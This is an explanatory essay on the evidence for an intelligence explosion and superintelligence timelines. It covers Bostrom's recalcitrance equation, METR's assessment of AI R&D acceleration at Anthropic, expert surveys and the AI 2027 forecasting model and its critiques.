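Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a simple equation for this:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving a system. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its present level. Suppose a machine does all its own design work, so its optimization power equals its intelligence, *I*, which starts at 1. How its intelligence grows then depends on how recalcitrance changes as *I* rises.

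| Recalcitrance | Growth | Level at time 0.9 | Level at time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = *I*² | 10 | no finite value after time 1 |
| 1 (constant) | d*I*/d*t* = *I* | 2.5 | 20 |
| *I* | d*I*/d*t* = 1 | 1.9 | 4 |
| *I*² | d*I*/d*t* = 1/*I* | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The machine has fully automated its own improvement in every row, but only in the first row does growth reach infinity in finite time. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, and in the last two rows the percentage growth rate falls from the start. So we can't infer that there will be an explosion from the fact that machines will design machines, unless we also have evidence about recalcitrance.

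Bostrom suggests several reasons why the difficulty of making a system more intelligent might be low, but Thorstad finds them weak. Engineers might quickly improve the first emulated brain, or a system might learn from a much larger library or run on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of this could happen but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough. People already have the Library of Congress, and it has helped them only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough, or that a system might become good enough at general reasoning to start improving itself, but Thorstad thinks these suggestions restate the hypothesis.

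### Evidence from Turing and transistors

Chalmers assumes that better designers make proportionately better machines, and supports this by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He says a relatively small difference in ability led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when all the easy improvements were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example is weak evidence about intelligence itself. Both replies are sound, and the first applies to any short run of data, however recent.

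Bostrom uses Moore's law as evidence that recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement, falls as 1/*I*. If a system's capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before, so the effort per unit halves each time. Thorstad objects that effort was far from constant, because each doubling of hardware capacity took eighteen times as much research at the end of the period as at the beginning. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising and that Bostrom's model would not support even exponential growth.

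The transistor figures alone don't justify that conclusion. The eighteenfold rise is in the effort per doubling, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit. With the number of transistors doubling every two years, a doubling in 2014 took eighteen times the effort of one in 1971 but added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per transistor had fallen more than 150,000-fold. If research effort had grown as fast as the transistor count, instead of eighteenfold, progress would have sped up enormously.

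Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence rises much more slowly than transistor counts. If every doubling of transistors adds the same small amount of design ability, the relevant measure is the effort per doubling. That effort rose, so growth would eventually slow down. The disagreement is about how much design ability each improvement adds, which transistor counts don't measure.

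### Measuring the returns to research

Economists approach the problem through *elasticity*, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues consider how much faster researchers improve AI algorithms when their existing algorithms are 1% more efficient, with human labour and computing held fixed. If improvement is more than 1% faster, the growth rate of efficiency rises without additional labour or computing, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. If it is exactly 1% faster, growth is exponential, as with constant recalcitrance. If it is less than 1% faster, the growth rate falls over time.

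More efficient algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They leave fewer easy discoveries or open the way to new ones, and they make AI more capable, so that it can do more of the research. The strength of the second effect is the product of the strengths of its steps. For example, if algorithms 1% more efficient make AI 0.5% more capable, and AI 1% more capable makes research 0.8% faster, the second effect contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the first effect also contributes 0.4, the total is 0.8, and progress slows down. If AI became useful enough that a 1% gain in its capability made research 1.4% faster, the second effect would contribute 0.7, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

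Leaving out AI's own contribution to research, the elasticity has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and estimates for AI algorithms are also below 1. Thorstad is therefore right about how research has usually gone. An intelligence explosion would require AI's contribution to make up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether self-improvement accelerates. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many tests. For self-sustaining acceleration, each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that the gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, a five-point rise would multiply research productivity by about 1.5, less than the doubling needed for self-sustaining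 acceleration.

That is evidence against an explosion already under way, but weak evidence about the next few years because the return per point has been rising. Two of the economists describe the estimate as very loose and a first draft in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. They list several ways an acceleration could fade and do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

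### Can better ideas replace experiments?

One of those possible obstacles is a shortage of computing power. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a lot of chips. Suppose AI let them work ten times as fast, with no more chips than before. Progress might become nearly ten times as fast if careful thought could replace most experiments, but its pace would hardly change if every idea needed a fixed amount of computing and the chips were already in full use.

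Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a model between these extremes, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Ten times the labour with the same computing makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. Extra labour always helps a little more in this model, whereas in a model with a true bottleneck it stops helping beyond some point.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour could replace computing. Two versions of their model gave conflicting results, so the data do not settle the title's question. Growing companies tend to hire people and buy chips at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate.

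Besides limited computing power, Cunningham and colleagues consider whether progress could be held back by a shortage of good data or by AI agents lacking the "taste" to choose worthwhile research problems. They also point out that algorithms have historically improved while computing power was growing, so the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 doesn't prove that software could have advanced as far alone.

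### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported the figure for the technology site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

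The rise is striking even if the raters were somewhat generous, but it measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. Suppose the 26% consists of tasks that people used to lead. If Claude takes as long over them as people did, the pace doesn't change. If Claude finishes them instantly and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job takes 74% as long, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast. This estimate leaves out Claude's help with work people still lead and any extra work the freed researchers do.

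The tasks also differ in value. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. If the robot picks only the low fruit, its share of the harvest can be large even though people could easily have picked those apples. It speeds up the harvest much more if it reaches apples that take people all day to pick.

Counting code has similar problems. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa used a standard economic formula to calculate that, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code would mean √8, or about 2.8, times the research output.

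Kwa makes the large assumption that the new lines of code are as good as the old ones and no more verbose. But one study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in a well-known coding benchmark.

Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to measuring research judgement by testing whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is relevant to the worry about taste, although choosing the next step in somebody else's project is easier than deciding which project to start.

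Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey in an Anthropic risk report and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what Anthropic's survey question was and how long people spent answering it. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether "four times more productive" refers to typing code, finishing projects or making discoveries.

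### Twice as fast at one company

The best direct evidence about pace comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They studied internal records, including the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

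METR's finding is narrower than the headlines suggested. It concerns well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and may not extend to open-ended work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Estimates of the acceleration are also uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how difficult the test questions were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,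 2026). Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models are consistent with one model having been a leap while the pace otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. Sceptics who relied on the public record weren't unreasonable, but they lacked the most important data.

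Readers still can't check much of the case. METR had the right to say where Anthropic had removed information, and it reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but the public has to rely on the judgement of a few people who saw the evidence, and they didn't all agree. The team wrote that it would not have been surprised by a pace 1.3 times the old one, or 3 times.

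### Was AI the cause?

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train new models as the explanation. It judged, subjectively, that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025 but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher said AI had let people try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to code. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

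If AI caused most of the doubling in pace, it must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to around a tenfold increase in research labour.

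In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds that this agrees surprisingly well with an estimate she calls very uncertain. But the agreement adds little support for the estimate, because staff answered with emoji reactions in a chat program and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Her calculation also assumes that Anthropic's computing for experiments did not increase unusually. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and computing doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. After allowing for extra computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration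 below 50%.

If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, AI was also indirectly responsible for the part of the speed-up that came from the extra chips. But an intelligence explosion through software alone couldn't rely on a growing supply of chips. Detailed monthly figures on how much computing went to experiments would help us estimate how much of the doubling could have happened without the extra chips.

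Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies here, since one company's progress over one year is only a small part of a long-run trend. That year is still more informative than the period in Turing's example, because it followed decades of AI research in which many of the easiest discoveries had already been made. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

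### From a faster pace to a rising one

Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. The company's public report in August put the speed-up at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

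Such a threshold is useful as a warning, but a company could cross it without an explosion. Progress could become twice as fast and then stay at that pace, whereas in an explosion it would keep getting faster. Epoch AI has compared several trend models for AI's abilities, including a straight line, a line that bends at a certain date, which would fit a single speed-up, and curves that get continually steeper, which would fit a continuing one. A year of results from a few models could easily fit either pattern.

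Even a steepening curve could have causes other than self-improvement, such as more staff and more chips. Researchers therefore need to measure how quickly algorithms improve as AI gets better, after correcting for human labour and computing. To help with this, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside their laboratories, how they divide research spending between people, data and different uses of computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

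A company could also randomly assign similar research teams, with equal staff and computing budgets, to use either its newest model or the previous one. After a few months, it would compare how much each group had reduced the computing needed to train a system of a given ability. If the newer model scored five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the teams using it would have to be about twice as productive to meet the 15% threshold.

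One success wouldn't be enough, because returns can change as ideas run out or chips become scarce. If each new model improved less on the last and the gain per point fell well below 15%, that would be evidence that the acceleration was fading, even if AI led all the research. If the gain stayed above the threshold for several generations, Thorstad could no longer object that believers had sampled only one point on the curve.

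AI could still become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call such abilities "narrow" and distinguish them from the "broad" abilities that matter to the wider economy. To test for growth in general intelligence, the company would also have to measure each new model on work outside AI research, such as planning a vaccine trial or preparing a legal case.

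## Can trends, surveys and forecasts justify a date?

Experiments like these could show whether AI research is speeding up, but they wouldn't tell anyone when superintelligence will arrive. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can make predictions of that kind scientifically:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
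2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history by scientific methods.

Popper's reason for the second premise was that people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow. For example, anyone who could have set out the theory of relativity in 1890 would have discovered it then. The argument seems to apply clearly to superintelligence, since building it presumably takes knowledge that nobody has yet.

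But people can often predict what a technology will do without knowing the discoveries behind it. Chipmakers in 1975 couldn't have described the transistors of 1995, yet those who expected a chip to hold about a thousand times as many were right. Vinge took this view of the singularity in 1983. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes him as writing that the technical process behind it "cannot yet be predicted" but is "not important".

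That is too confident. Predicting a capability works best when many different discoveries could produce it. Engineers had dozens of ways to shrink a transistor, so it hardly mattered if one failed. Prediction works badly when the capability depends on one discovery unlike any before it, and people disagree about whether superintelligence needs such a discovery. Popper himself applied his conclusion only to events that depend on new knowledge, and he accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

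### Two curves that start alike

Popper also warned against confusing trends with laws. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. His example was population growth, which could continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period. Another also starts at 1 and grows at almost the same rate, but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000.

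| Periods elapsed | Keeps doubling | Levels off at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five periods the two quantities differ by about 3%, which a small measurement error could hide. After ten, one is twice the other. Someone with only the first five readings can't tell which quantity she is measuring, however carefully she fits a curve to them.

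Knowing what causes a trend can help a forecaster judge how long it will last. A biologist who knows how much food a dish contains can estimate the maximum number of bacteria long before they get near it. For AI, a forecaster needs to know what drives progress and how long each driver can continue. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd identified four drivers: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing time to answer, and software that lets them work as agents. He argued that all four would keep working until 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that they have so far, although progress was faster than he expected.

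Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology levels off, but he argues that a new one takes over as the old one flattens, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Fisher and Severini call this "a cascade of S-curves". Computing did move from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors in this way, but past replacements don't show that the next one will be ready in time. The historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal mining, and by 1909 he was predicting that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Technology changed a great deal over that period, but his prediction was wrong.

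### Asking the experts

Forecasters who don't trust a trend can survey people who know the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, that asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents were told to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. Their median estimates were a 10% chance of such machines by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. They also gave a median 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty.

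The result depended on who answered. The largest group, with 72 of the 170 replies, had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised. They described people at these conferences as committed to the view that AI research should return to pursuing general intelligence. This group's median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2040, while the other three groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050. It also gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level machines, compared with 50% among the most cited AI authors, only 29 of whom replied.

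Müller and Bostrom also report a poll with very different results, taken at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than fifty years for machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said this would never happen.

Even a survey of the whole field overrepresents believers to some extent, because few people spend their careers on something they consider hopeless. Fisher and Severini therefore want to broaden who counts as an expert. They argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society come largely from different views of history and technological change, on which computer scientists have no special authority. A broader panel would better represent informed opinion, but its forecasts wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

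AI Impacts avoids relying on a few conferences by surveying people who have published at leading AI venues. Its newest survey, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Earlier surveys of AI researchers gave these dates for an even chance of human-level or better machines:

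| Year of survey | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The first row is from Müller and Bostrom's survey, which used a less demanding milestone than the others. The next two dates come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and the last two from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The dates are steady from 2016 to 2022, although the combined date of people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved from 2062 to 2076. Four years later, a new sample gave a much earlier date than any of these.

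The wording of a survey question affects the answers at least as much as when it is asked. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047, but didn't expect an even chance of every occupation being fully automatable until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how respondents reacted to the two questions.

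Analysts also have to use judgement to turn survey answers into a date. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. A similar choice makes a large difference in Müller and Bostrom's data, where the median date for an even chance was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because some respondents chose very distant years. Both figures leave out the people who ticked "never".

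Surveys are good evidence that experts take human-level AI seriously and disagree about when to expect it, but poor evidence for any particular year. In 2025, a quarter of the experts on one forecasting panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it a 30% chance. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

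### Wrong in both directions

Believers in AI have a long record of missed dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. But when Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, the most common answer was that computing at the level of an adult human was more than fifty years away.

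In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found that more than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which suggested that people were choosing a comfortably distant date instead of reasoning from evidence. They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts'.

The finding about experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, noticed that the published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, including whether it rested on expert authority. They agreed that this was an error. Their data therefore can't show that expertise is useless for predicting AI, though many readers concluded that it did. The clustering of dates was a separate finding, and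 it doesn't always hold, since the dates in the surveys in the table above range from 24 to 42 years ahead.

Sceptics have missed badly too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players nineteen years later. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". The 2024 survey of AI researchers was also far too cautious about mathematics, giving a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of that kind.

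Todd compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. That record is a reason not to dismiss their forecasts as salesmanship, although their motive to exaggerate is still a reason to check them.

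These results cover a short period in which progress sped up, so they favour whoever expected the most progress. Forecasters predicted the wider economy more accurately. Most expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there haven't been any.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. 2027 was not any author's median estimate, but they thought it plausible and supported it with a computer model. The model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply as a person.

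One version of the model measured AI systems by METR's *time horizon*. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters set this horizon at 15 minutes in 2025 and its first doubling time at 4.5 months. Each then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic chose one and a half months. The model added some time for the system to become cheap, then shortened the wait to allow for AI's help with research.

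The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to steady doubling and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second curve is the main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. Its doublings add up like the ever shorter design cycles in Solomonoff's speed explosion:

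4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 45 months

The curve completes infinitely many doublings within 45 months, so it reaches any threshold in that time. The next table shows how long each curve takes to grow from 15 minutes to three thresholds. It counts 2,000 working hours as a year and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

| Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
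| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion years | 238 months | just under 45 months |

Lifland's stricter threshold delays the superhuman coder by more than two years if the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, but by only about eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last. When a Reddit user reduced the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the full simulation still gave a median of 2035. Much of the forecast therefore comes from the model's equations, which give even such a weak system a superhuman coder's abilities within about ten years.

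Titotal also objected that the forecasters had not explained why they chose the 10% and had allowed no uncertainty about it. The forecasters' evidence included METR's finding that the time horizon had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every 7 months since 2019. But a single switch to a faster steady pace or a temporary burst would also fit those figures.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it and agreed with some of its points. He changed the model so that the 10% could vary. The group also defended its model more broadly, arguing that it was the least bad one available and that publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve on it. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique but likewise argues that such models are useful. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* suggests titotal sometimes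 demanded too close a match with past data.

Being the least bad model available is a good reason to publish a model, but it doesn't justify trusting the model's date. If all the available models are poor, a forecaster should give a wide range. The group later conceded much of titotal's point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear which finite horizon, if any, would correspond to fully automated coding, and that disagreements about the curve could lead to vastly different dates.

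They therefore added other methods. Their favourite uses *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so they estimate how quickly the excess over 1 doubles. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after the next. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but the method depends on knowing how much AI helps engineers now.

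The scenario's predictions have held up better than the criticism of its model might suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. Most of their predictions without numbers were on schedule. They had expected the largest AI company to be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. But a poor model can produce good results, particularly when forecasters also use their own judgement, so this record supports the forecasters more than it supports their equation.

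### From 2029 back to 2027

The group's dates have moved a good deal. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. He defined this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A few months later he moved the median to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave an even chance that a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", would come before 2029. A company that had one would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work with the world's best human team and no AI.

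The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

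They used several methods to turn this into a date. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their full model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by as much as METR's figures implied. The median arrival date in those runs was February 2027.

Most of these methods use METR's report or figures from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent, and an error in that evidence would affect several results at once. The many forecasters who revised their dates that month don't each add independent evidence either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, traces many of these changes to METR's report, including a new forecast from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

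Headlines can make such forecasts sound more definite than they are. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the news site Nextgov, Croxton (2026) reports that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", but someone who thought it had only a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 could agree with that.

### Calibration and changes of mind

A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily useful. If it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anybody decide when to carry an umbrella.

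Superintelligence would arrive at most once, so forecasters can only check their calibration on nearer questions. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off".

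One surprise of that kind proves little, since events with a 7% chance should happen 7 times in 100. Several surprises in the same direction are more worrying, but they aren't independent, because a forecaster who misjudges the general pace of AI will get questions about mathematics, programming and revenue wrong together. Even accurate forecasts on such questions only weakly support a date for superintelligence, which might depend on obstacles that none of the questions cover.

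The AI Futures Project's changes of date should be judged in a similar way. Forecasters ought to revise their dates when they learn something, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance, and will raise this to 70% if a new model passes a test and lower it to 30% if the model fails. If she thinks the model is equally likely to pass or fail, her expected future forecast is still 50%. If she expected her forecast to rise on average, she should have raised it already.

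So the eighteen-month shift in Kokotajlo's date in a single update doesn't discredit his forecasting. A better test is how likely the earlier forecasts made what happened next. In August, even the group's most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. If someone had trusted that model and a rival equally, and the rival had given the same result a 40% chance, then after seeing that result she should trust the rival more than ten times as much.

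The surprise may come partly from the measurement, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by a much smaller acceleration. If the measurement is right, the model predicted progress that was too slow. That error doesn't support the view that AI will take many decades, but it does weaken the case for the February 2027 date. The date comes from the few runs that happened to match the new figure, and the model gave such runs a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Until they find it, a wider range of dates would be easier to justify.

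By January 2028 everyone will know whether a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027. If it didn't, that one miss wouldn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, because "probably" allows for some misses. Their calibration would be easier to judge if they also published probabilities for how much AI will be speeding up research in each quarter before then, and said in advance what would count as a deliberate slowdown.

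## When may an "if" be treated as a reason to act now?

Even with a well-calibrated forecast of superintelligence, governments and companies still have to decide how much money and attention to spend on something that may never happen. Philosophers had a similar argument twenty years ago about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Enthusiasts expected it to bring thought-reading devices, new senses and even immortality, and ethicists began to debate whether these would be good.

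In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described a mistake in this debate that he called foreshortening the conditional. A writer begins with a possibility, such as machines that can read minds, and moves on to a consequence that seems to need urgent action, such as new privacy laws. Readers then worry about privacy and forget that nobody knows how to build the machine.

### From "if we could" to a duty to fund

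Nordmann's clearest example is research on ageing. He accepts that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. In the foreshortened version of the argument, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant time is already complicit in murder, so everyone has a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

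The original sentence is about whether withholding a working treatment would be murder. Anyone who uses the foreshortened version assumes that it would be, and accuses people of murder merely for doubting that a treatment is coming. Unlike a doctor who knowingly keeps a working drug from a dying patient, a minister who declines to fund research on ageing doesn't know whether the research would succeed, whether her money would speed it up, or whether the same money would save more lives if spent on malaria. She has no duty to fund the research until somebody gives her good answers to those questions.

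People have since argued about AI in the same way. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that if people hold AI back, the deaths it could have prevented are a form of murder. Opponents of AI make the same mistake if they call its developers murderers because a superintelligence might kill everyone.

Nordmann also accuses Bostrom, less fairly, of leaping from uncertainty to equal probability. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. But someone can consider a possibility without thinking it as likely as not, as homeowners do when they insure against fire.

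### Nordmann's other objections

Nordmann distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it, from what is technically possible, meaning that people can build it. A bridge across the Atlantic is physically possible, but nobody can build one. Chalmers's argument that the brain is a machine supports the physical possibility of superintelligence. Anyone who wants governments to prepare for it also needs evidence that people could build it, and roughly when.

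Writers often use a trend to argue from one kind of possibility to the other. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the minutes, similar progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020.

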